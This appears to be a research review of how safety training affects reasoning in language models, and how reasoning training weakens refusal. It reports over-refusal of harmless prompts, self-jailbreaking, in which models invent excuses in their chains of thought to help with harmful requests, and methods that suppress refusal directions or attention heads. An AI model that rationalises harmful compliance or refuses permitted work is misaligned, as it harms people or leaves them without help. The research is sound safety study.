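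Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and is by far the largest model in these experiments. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose chain of thought also handled the risk properly rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects used here to measure general ability, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU depends much less on long chains of thought than AIME does, so this result provides little evidence about whether mathematics and programming ability survived at that scale.

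### Whether the cost belongs to safety

The large losses all come from training that moved the model far from its normal reasoning, through one-line thoughts, another model's reasoning or unrestricted changes to the weights. The methods with small losses each avoid at least one of these, though they differ in which. STAR-1 uses another model's text and changes every weight, but it does so gently and with full chains of thought. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used one-line thoughts with a tiny update. Each of these models became much safer, so most of the 31-point loss must come from how Huang and colleagues taught refusal rather than from refusal itself. Several experiments still show a loss of a few points, which is hard to distinguish from zero on benchmarks of this size.

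Mathematics scores may also fail to show the remaining loss of reasoning ability. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DirectRefusal did no measurable harm to Qwen3-8B's reasoning, but the model refused 37.6% of harmless prompts that looked alarming. The 7-billion-weight SAVeR² model, in the version with the safety scores given above, refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, while the original model refused 4.7%. Extra training on harmless examples reduced the SAVeR² model's rate to 22.3% but lowered its safety score by about three points. A model that can't tell a question about switching off the lights from one about killing someone has misunderstood the request, and benchmarks like AIME don't test for that kind of misunderstanding.

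None of these experiments could have detected reasoning ability lost in earlier safety training. They all add safety training to a finished reasoning model, and many of those models descend from chat models that had already learned to refuse. Lee and colleagues say that ThinkSafe assumes the student has kept some knowledge of safety from earlier training, and that it may not work on a base model that never had any. A rank-1 update may be sufficient for a similar reason, if it only has to reactivate something the model already learned. In that case the experiments measure how much reasoning ability is lost when safety is restored, and the "before" score already reflects any loss from the original safety training.

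To measure the full effect of safety training on reasoning, a developer would have to train two models from the same base, with the same reasoning training and the same amount of data, but leave refusals and other safety examples out of one. If the two models then solved equally hard problems equally often, safety training would not have reduced reasoning ability at any stage. The developer would have to leave refusals out from the start, because removing them from a finished model takes further training, which could itself do damage.

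## What reasoning training does to refusal

Reasoning training can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which is the reverse of the safety tax. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a chat model on worked problems made it give harmful answers much more often, although the problems contained nothing harmful. A developer who wants only better reasoning may therefore also change how safe the model is. In later experiments, the increase in harmful answers ranged from zero to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the training.

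### Mathematics and harmful compliance

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, called the effect reasoning-induced misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA, the restricted kind of update that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. Four were ordinary dense models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and four were mixture-of-experts models, which have more weights but use only some of them for each token. Before and after training, they gave each model the 300 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

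The training data came from three mathematics datasets. MATH401 contains arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two decimals, with no chain of thought. MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of about 7,400 school word problems, both include written solutions. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of about 1 percentage point after training on MATH401 or MATH500, and by about 5 points after GSM8K.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, suggesting that harder problems draw out more varied reasoning, including bad habits. But their ranking of the datasets by difficulty is questionable. GSM8K problems take several steps but use only primary-school mathematics, while MATH500 includes competition problems. The models were also trained on far more GSM8K data, with about 22,000 solutions over three epochs, against 3,500 over seven epochs of MATH500. The amount of training might explain the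 difference just as well.

A control built from the same GSM8K stories tests whether reasoning was responsible. Its questions each ask for a fact the model can copy from the text, such as what Natalia sold to her friends. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points, after training on GSM8K, the copying control, and two sets of longer solutions, one careful and one careless.

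| | GSM8K | Copying control | Careful solutions | Careless solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
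| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +1.83 | +14.85 |

Learning to copy had almost no effect on harmfulness on average, which supports the view that reasoning matters. However, the two models whose harmfulness rose most after training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also became much more harmful after learning to copy, so most of their rise seems to come from further training of any kind. Qwen3-4B and Phi3.5-Mini are better evidence for an effect of reasoning, since only the real mathematics problems made them more harmful. The other four models hardly changed after GSM8K.

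The effect also appears outside mathematics. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the four dense models' rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 5.8 points after training on logic puzzles and 3.1 points after training on commonsense questions. OLMo2-1B became slightly safer both times.

### Careful and careless reasoning

The last two columns of the table test which features of the reasoning matter. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read Qwen3-4B's responses to mathematics problems and harmful requests and list recurring faults. They grouped these into three "effort-minimizing" patterns:

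- Confirmatory reasoning looks for support for an initial answer without re-examining it.
- Heuristic reliance substitutes a familiar shortcut for analysis.
- Instruction deviation settles for doing part of what the task requires.

GPT-4o-mini then made two versions of a set of long GSM8K solutions, one with the patterns removed and one with them inserted, keeping the edits small so that the results stayed correct. Training on the version without the patterns made five of the eight models safer. Training on the version with them made all eight more harmful, although OLMo2-1B barely changed. Both versions had the same subject matter and similar lengths, so neither mathematics nor long chains of thought can explain the difference.

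This comparison is the most informative in the study because it suggests that how a model learns to reason can affect refusal more than how much reasoning it learns. A reward for correct final answers would be the same for both versions. But GPT-4o-mini's list of faults to insert included making up figures and trying to please an evaluator, so the careless solutions may have taught a kind of dishonesty as well as carelessness. In that case, the result is close to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad work makes a model misbehave more widely.

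Careful reasoning did not protect every model. Mixtral's rate of harmful answers rose by 29 points after training on the careful solutions, more than after training on ordinary GSM8K.

### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model's safety training fails. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models can produce a similar effect even when the user has not worded the request that way. Given a plainly harmful request, the model writes in its chain of thought that the user might be a security tester, a student or a novelist, although the user has not said so, and then helps on that assumption.

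The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 313 harmful requests. The models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After training on mathematics, science or code, the rate rose to between 60% and 95%. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought containing at least one excuse for complying (self-jailbreaking), so this explains only part of the rise. GPT-5 did the counting, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 examples.

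These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues. Yong and Bach counted answers as harmful if they were rated at least 2 out of 5, rather than at least 3. They also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which may have ended some chains before the model reconsidered its answer. Most of their models had also had much heavier reasoning training than a LoRA update on school problems. Neither the rating threshold nor the token limit explains the gap between the models before and after training.

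The models still recognised harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought before going on to help. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to label the requests safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time.

The excuses seem to contribute to the harmful answers. Yong and Bach took 102 cases from s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model in the Safety Tax experiment, and had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten ones hardly changed it. Artificially restoring the signal for harm after an excuse brought back many refusals.

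Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding safety examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning problems. With only 50 safety examples, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests in their safety tests and kept its accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. A developer can therefore prevent much of the loss of refusal by including a few safety examples in reasoning training.

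### Three routes to a reasoning model

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of behaving safely. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared reasoning models with corresponding chat models on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar questions. They judged only the final answers of the models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

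It grouped the reasoning models by training method: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning with methods such as GRPO, or distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output. The groups overlap because distillation is usually a form of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives some of the averages. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages.

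| | Chat models | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct ethical judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

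Every method of reasoning training made some behavior worse, but which behavior depended on the method. Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled toxicity and left stereotyping unchanged under neutral instructions, while reinforcement learning nearly tripled stereotyping. All three groups of reasoning models refused more harmless ethics questions than the chat models did, but two of them also more often attempted questions about events they could not know about, where declining was the better response.

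The audit's headline comparison shows declines on all six dimensions, including a fall in safety from 80% to 20%, but it combines results from different training methods, which makes the damage look more uniform than it was. The safety figure comes from distilled models, the stereotyping figure from reinforcement learning, and the other four from supervised fine-tuning. For privacy, the comparison shows that the share of cases in which a model protected personal details fell from 77.6% to 17.3% after supervised fine-tuning. In the same test, distillation raised that share to 94.9%.

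The pairs may not be properly matched either. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that DeepSeek made some of its distilled models from base models that had never been through chat training. These distilled models can't have lost the chat model's refusals, because they never had them. The reinforcement learning group has a similar problem because it includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers started from a distilled R1 model. DeepScaleR's differences from the chat model therefore don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

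### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the Amazon study *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues argue more optimistically that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening refusal. They also give a mathematical condition under which safety would not change.

Their model treats each response to a prompt as following one of a finite number of paths, or patterns of reasoning. Path r has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and a probability s(r) of being safe. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. If p₀ is the starting distribution over paths, the best possible result is

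p*(r) = p₀(r) · w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = e^(g(r)/β)

Training thus makes successful paths more likely and leaves the paths themselves alone. The resulting change in average safety is

E*[s] − E₀[s] = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), measures whether safe paths tend to be successful, and both it and E[w] are calculated on the starting model. Suppose half the paths succeed and training gives the successful paths four times the weight of the others. If 80% of both kinds are safe, average safety stays at 80%. If 70% of the successful paths and 90% of the unsuccessful ones are safe, average safety falls from 80% to 74%. Average safety stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent. Cho and colleagues think a well-designed reward can make them independent, for example by being zero outside the target task.

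The derivation also assumes that training reaches the best possible result on the prompt in question. But the reward and the KL penalty are averages over the training prompts, which are mathematics problems, so they don't constrain how the model answers a request for help with a crime. The theorem would apply to such requests if training could adjust the response to each prompt separately, but one set of weights produces all the responses. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a change learned on mathematics spreads to harmful requests.

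Cho and colleagues prove that when independence fails, the change in safety is at most √χ²(p*‖p₀), where χ² is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. This bound is often too loose to help. Safety is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1, but the bound is about 2 if the starting model takes the successful paths 20% of the time and training makes it take them almost always. The experiments used a β of 0.001 or less, at which the theoretical optimum puts nearly all its probability on the most successful paths.

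The experimental evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models tested on 1,418 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning but rose by 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning. The results for the largest models, given here in percentages, also show how much each kind of training improved reasoning. "Harmful" is the rate of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails, which contains 1,000 of the prompts.

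| | MATH500 | AIME24 | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B (supervised) | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
| s1.1-32B (supervised) | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3 |

Reinforcement learning changed refusal less, but it also taught this model very little. The model solved only one more of the 30 AIME24 problems. Its rate of harmful answers still rose by nearly six points, well outside the margin of error, although the four smaller sets of prompts showed little change. The comparison is therefore between a model that changed slightly and two that changed much more.

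Other models in the study did improve substantially through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH500, and its rate of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 52.6%. But it already answered most of the harmful requests before this training, so it had little refusal to lose. The best evidence for Cho and colleagues is CodeR1, which started from a safety-trained 7-billion-weight chat model and learned to write code. Its rate of harmful answers rose only from 14.3% to 14.9%, but they don't report how much its programming improved.

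Yong and Bach's results count against any general guarantee that reinforcement learning preserves refusals. Their nine models included some trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, such as UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which learned from 47,000 mathematics problems, and these also became far more harmful. Reinforcement learning probably weakens refusal less than imitation does for the same amount of training, but no one in these studies took a model that reliably refused, made it much better at reasoning through verifiable rewards alone, and showed that it still refused.

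### Reasoning models among the safest

Comparisons of finished models give better evidence that strong reasoning and reliable refusal can coexist. Li and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, on five safety benchmarks. They ranked the models by their worst results, including results under attack. The three safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, all reasoning models. The least safe families included DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which are also reasoning models.

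The ranking shows that reasoning and safety can be separated in behaviour, since a model can reason well and refuse reliably. It doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, because developers differ in how much safety training they add. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between model families reflect different investments in safety. From comparisons within families, they conclude that simple distillation on reasoning data generally weakens safety. Under one kind of attack, the rate of unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into it.

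### Why refusal weakens

The simplest explanation is forgetting. Any further training can overwrite earlier learning, and the copying control suggests that this happened to Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Reasoning models still identify harm almost perfectly, so they can't have lost that ability, but they could have lost the tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing depend on different directions in a model's activity, so training could damage one without damaging the other.

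The evidence is mixed on whether the models that moved furthest from their starting point lost the most, as they should have if general forgetting were the only cause. Kini and colleagues measured this movement by KL divergence in models with 1.5 billion weights. As this explanation predicts, the model made by supervised fine-tuning had drifted furthest. On the toxicity prompts, however, the distilled model had drifted slightly further than the reinforcement learning model (357 against 346), even though distilled models were on average much less toxic. KL divergence also accumulates over every token, so a long chain of thought inflates it. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the correlation between KL divergence and the change in harmful answers ranged from 0.89 in one model to −0.80 in another.

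Another possibility is that models learn a habit of answering. Every problem in a reasoning dataset has a solution, and every worked example gives one. In s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach found a strong shift towards compliance at the last token of the harmful request, before the model had written its chain of thought. The excuses may therefore justify an inclination to answer that the model already has. Fifty refusals among a thousand solutions would break the pattern, which is consistent with the remedy's success. But the copying control also contained only answered questions, and it made six of the eight models safer. The increase in refusals of harmless ethics questions doesn't fit a general habit of answering either.

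Refusal also depends on whether a model writes a chain of thought before answering. Qwen3 models can answer with or without one, so researchers can test its effect without changing the weights. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 7.6% to 23.1%, and three other Qwen3 models also became more harmful. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in four models on another benchmark, where the average rate of unsafe answers was 9.3% without thinking and 10.8% with it. The rate with thinking was 16.3% when unsafe thoughts were counted as well as unsafe answers. One of the four, GLM-4.5-Air, was safer with thinking on. A model can use a chain of thought to justify a harmful answer or to reconsider it, and which it does probably depends on what its training rewarded.

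Yan and colleagues favour the explanation that safety and reasoning compete for the same neurons. To find "safety-critical" neurons, they added an explicit malicious purpose to each harmful request, which makes a model much more likely to refuse, and recorded which neurons became more active. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Switching off the safety-critical neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for the random neurons.

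They then measured how the neurons changed during mathematics training. Let δ_s be the average shrinkage in activity on harmful requests, and δ_m the average growth in activity on mathematics problems. Their score, the reciprocal activation shift, is the harmonic mean of the two:

RAS = 2 · δ_s · δ_m / (δ_s + δ_m)

The score is high only when both changes are large. For example, two changes of 0.4 give a score of 0.4, but changes of 0.7 and 0.1 give only 0.175. In all four dense models, careless solutions produced a higher score than careful ones. Across eight checkpoints (versions saved during GSM8K training), the score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers was 0.89 for Qwen3-4B, 0.71 for both OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. The average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons.

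With eight checkpoints, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test, and only the Qwen3-4B result is well above that. Checkpoints from one training run also aren't independent, since many quantities rise steadily during training. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons gave a correlation of 0.68, almost as high as the safety-critical ones.

The experiment that switched neurons off is stronger evidence of an overlap, but it doesn't show that the overlap is specific to safety and reasoning. Yan and colleagues selected neurons that respond strongly to a change in the request, and these may have a general function, such as representing what the user wants. Switching them off would then damage many abilities. A better test would compare the effect of switching off these neurons with that of switching off equally active neurons unconnected to refusal, and measure abilities other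 than mathematics, such as translation or recalling facts.

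## Whether safety and reasoning are separate inside the model

When Yan and colleagues switched off neurons that they linked to safety, mathematics performance also fell, so some parts of a model seem to serve both. Safety and reasoning can still be separable in mechanism even if they share neurons. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers called activations (2,048 of them in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model). Suppose two of those numbers are x and y, and the model refuses more readily as x + y rises and reasons better as x − y rises. Refusal and reasoning both depend on x and y, but raising x and y by the same amount changes only refusal. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, which combine many numbers, and measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means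 they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

### One direction for refusal

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in ordinary chat models, which answer without a chain of thought. According to the summary in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), suppressing activity along that direction reliably stopped the models from refusing and barely affected their general abilities. This was good evidence that the mechanism for refusal can be separated from those for general ability. It was weaker evidence about safety as a whole, since Zhao and colleagues later found that recognition of harm has a separate direction.

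Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Suppressing a refusal direction made all four more willing to help with harmful requests, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically cut their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of the original score. Refusal may overlap with reasoning more in these models than in chat models. The directions may also have been mixed with more information unrelated to refusal, since one of the two versions came from activity averaged over whole chains of thought.

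A further experiment suggests why one direction has less control. In a chat model, refusal has to be determined before the first word of the answer, but in a reasoning model it can be determined during the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, had each model write five chains of thought for each request, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less in compliance than answers to the same request in general, which indicates that the outcome was not fixed before the reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

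In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on requests where the outcome depended on the chain of thought, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused or complied. For a request about identity theft, the model almost always refused when the chain began by remarking that someone was asking about the crime, and usually complied when it began by treating the crime as a puzzle to work out. The same openings had broadly similar effects in another model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

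A reasoning model's decision to refuse can depend on its reasoning, and no single point in the network has to control it. But a decision that changes with the wording of one opening sentence involves little deliberation, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. They also note that the models differ in size, so the training method may not explain the contrast between them.

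### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the tendency to refuse token by token through the chain of thought. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's activations. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the estimate rose as the model thought about a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the end of the thinking. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

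They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. The probe may therefore partly detect a harmful subject instead of an intention to refuse. If so, its high readings during the chain of thought would mean only that the model recognised harm, which other experiments had already shown.

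Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose a small set of examples for repairing two R1-Distill models. From a set of 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drops and retrained the models on those. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-weight model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-weight model. The models lost 1.0 and 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU. Training on all 40,000 examples made them slightly safer still on JailbreakBench but lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

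A small repair can therefore restore most refusals with little loss in MMLU-Pro score. The attention heads may still do more than suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues warn that one pattern of activity may serve several tasks, and that switching off many heads can make a model's output break down.

### The geometry of a trade-off

If safety and reasoning each have a direction, their angle should determine how far one can improve without the other getting worse. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, works this out for a single layer. Let v be the safety direction and c the direction in which some capability improves fastest, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the activations by δ, and the length of δ can be at most B. In practice B comes from the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. To a first approximation, the changes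 in safety and capability are

ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ

Choosing a value of ΔC fixes the part of the shift that lies along c, and that part changes safety by ΔC cos α. The rest of the shift can have a length of up to √(B² − ΔC²) and is most useful for safety when it points along the part of v that is at right angles to c, which has length sin α. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

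Young defines the tax rate as τ = cos²α. If capability must not change (ΔC = 0), the largest safety gain is B sin α, which equals B√(1 − τ).

The formula is correct, but Young wrongly describes α = 0, where the two directions coincide and τ = 1, as the case in which a trade-off is unavoidable. At that angle the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. A trade-off requires a negative cosine, and squaring the cosine removes its sign. The table compares the largest safety gain possible without changing capability with the result of moving directly along v and ignoring capability.

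| cos α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability fixed | Safety gain when ignoring capability | Resulting change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87B | B | +0.5B |
| 0 | 0 | B | B | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87B | B | −0.5B |

The first and last rows have the same tax rate, although safety training improves the capability in one and damages it in the other. Young recognises elsewhere that safety training can improve a capability, in a result about a "negative tax". τ is best understood as the strength of the interaction, whether helpful or harmful.

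With several capabilities, τ becomes the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space spanned by their directions. Some of that overlap will be accidental. If m capabilities unrelated to safety point in random directions in d dimensions, they contribute about m/d to τ, so 100 of them in 2,048 dimensions contribute about 0.05. This contribution shrinks in larger models unless m grows as fast as d. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves doesn't shrink, so Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing size. A tax that levels off would point to a real conflict.

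Safety also has more than one goal, and the same geometry applies to conflicts between them. Suppose that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones have directions with a cosine of ρ, and that a capability has cosines of a and b with them. If training must leave the capability unchanged, the effective cosine between the two safety goals becomes

(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With ρ = 0, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, this is about +0.33. Holding the capability fixed would make the two goals easier to achieve together, because changes in that capability help one and hurt the other.

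### Measuring both directions

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured both directions in Qwen2.5 chat models and then tried to use the result in training. They fine-tuned the models on another model's worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. These solutions had long chains of thought and no harmful content. They wanted to see whether this would reproduce reasoning-induced misalignment, which Yan and colleagues had reported. They counted it as present only if safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved.

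The table gives percentage scores before and after training. "Harmful" is the rate of harmful answers to 300 requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. All the models learned from AM-DeepSeek, a collection of solutions, except where the table lists MetaMathQA, a set of shorter mathematics solutions.

| | Harmful | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
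| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.00 → 20.33 | 69.1 → 57.9 | 29.7 → 28.6 | 4.2 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.33 → 25.33 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 10.4 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 7.00 → 6.33 | 82.9 → 82.7 | 38.4 → 46.7 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 7.00 → 4.67 | 82.9 → 83.2 | 38.4 → 44.2 | 13.3 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.00 → 12.67 | 69.1 → 66.6 | 29.7 → 24.8 | 4.2 → 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.67 → 5.00 | 71.1 → 63.1 | 28.8 → 28.8 | 11.7 → 6.3 |
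| Ministral 3 3B | 34.00 → 30.67 | 68.5 → 35.8 | 41.5 → 19.0 | 26.3 → 2.9 |

Only the first two rows meet the criterion. Among the others, Ministral lost much of its reasoning ability, so its result is weak evidence of how successful reasoning training affects safety. The model trained on MetaMathQA became slightly more harmful and also worse at reasoning. Gemma gave fewer harmful answers but did worse at mathematics and on SafetyBench.

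The 14-billion-parameter model is the most informative failure. Its GPQA score rose by 6 to 8 points and it became no more harmful, so reasoning training need not weaken refusal, even within one model family. However, it adopted the long thinking style of its training data on only one of 300 harmful requests, compared with 46% and 60% of requests for the two smaller models.

Most of the harmful answers followed long thinking. In the smaller models, about 40% of answers given after long thinking were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the rest. Neither model had become measurably better at reasoning, as their GPQA and AIME scores changed by no more than chance could explain. The loss of safety therefore accompanied a new way of responding rather than a gain in ability.

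Zhu and colleagues also trained two kinds of probe. One used a model's activations, before it had written anything, to classify the request as harmful or harmless. It was right about 98% of the time both before and after the reasoning training. The other predicted whether the model would refuse, and after the training it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it. They also write in their introduction that refusal fell to the level of chance, but only the probe's ability to predict refusal fell that far. In their tables, the models still avoided a harmful answer to about 75% and 80% of the requests.

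The probe may have failed because the decision had moved into the chain of thought. If a model decides there, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, activations from before the chain will predict the outcome poorly. The 14-billion-weight model fits this explanation, since it almost never thought at length and the same kind of probe became slightly more accurate after training. However, the probe had never been much better than guessing. At the first layer of the 3-billion-weight model where it beat the simple guess, it led by only about two requests in 300.

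### What the reasoning direction contains

Zhu and colleagues found the safety direction at each layer by pairing each of 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply, then averaging the difference between the resulting activations. They found the reasoning direction by averaging the difference in activations between correct solutions and the model's own incorrect ones, using problems from four sets of mathematics and science questions. They corrected the cosine to account for activations tending to vary more in some directions than in others.

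The cosine averaged about −0.13 in both models across the layers where training had most changed how the models handled harmful requests relative to harmless ones. It was positive in the earliest layers and negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and layer 4 onward in the larger one. It was much lower in the last few layers of the larger model, reaching −0.75.

The reasoning direction may not represent reasoning alone. The correct solutions came from answer keys and expert explanations, while the incorrect ones came from the model, so the two sets differ in authorship and probably in style and length. Comparing the model's own correct and incorrect solutions would remove most of these differences. The safety direction has a similar limitation because it depends on a single refusal wording. A negative cosine between the two directions might partly reflect the difference in style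 between a textbook and a stock apology.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far reasoning training moved each model along the safety direction on harmful requests. In the larger model, all the selected layers moved away from refusal. In the smaller model, some layers moved towards refusal and others away, and the average movement was almost zero. Among requests whose harmfulness rating changed, this movement correlated with the change in rating (0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one).

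They take the correlations as evidence that moving away from refusal makes a model more harmful. But they define movement towards refusal as positive, so a positive correlation with rising harmfulness would mean the opposite. They may have subtracted the later ratings from the earlier ones, which would reverse the sign, but they don't say whether they did.

### Penalising movement along the safety direction

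The safety-direction penalty is a term in the training objective that discourages this movement. Let d be the distance that a layer's activations have moved along the safety direction since training began. Zhu and colleagues minimised

loss = reasoning loss + γ × (average of d² over the chosen layers)

with γ = 0.5. They calculated the penalty on the reasoning problems alone and put no safety examples in the training loss. This could have failed to protect the models on harmful requests, because one change in the weights moves different inputs differently. In the larger model the protection did carry over, and movement on harmful requests almost disappeared in the chosen layers.

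| | Harmful | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B, reasoning training with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, original | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B, reasoning training with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

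Both models returned to roughly their original safety scores. On the reasoning tests, both scored lower on GPQA than before any training, although the larger one did better on AIME 2024.

The models' responses make the recovery look less complete. The larger model became safer mainly because it thought at length on 18% of harmful requests, down from 60%. When it did think at length, its answers were as likely to be harmful as before. The smaller model thought at length every time. Of its 300 responses, 181 got stuck in repetitive loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful material. The judge counted all 181 as refusals because it was given only the text after the chain of thought. Only 89 of the 300 responses were ordinary refusals.

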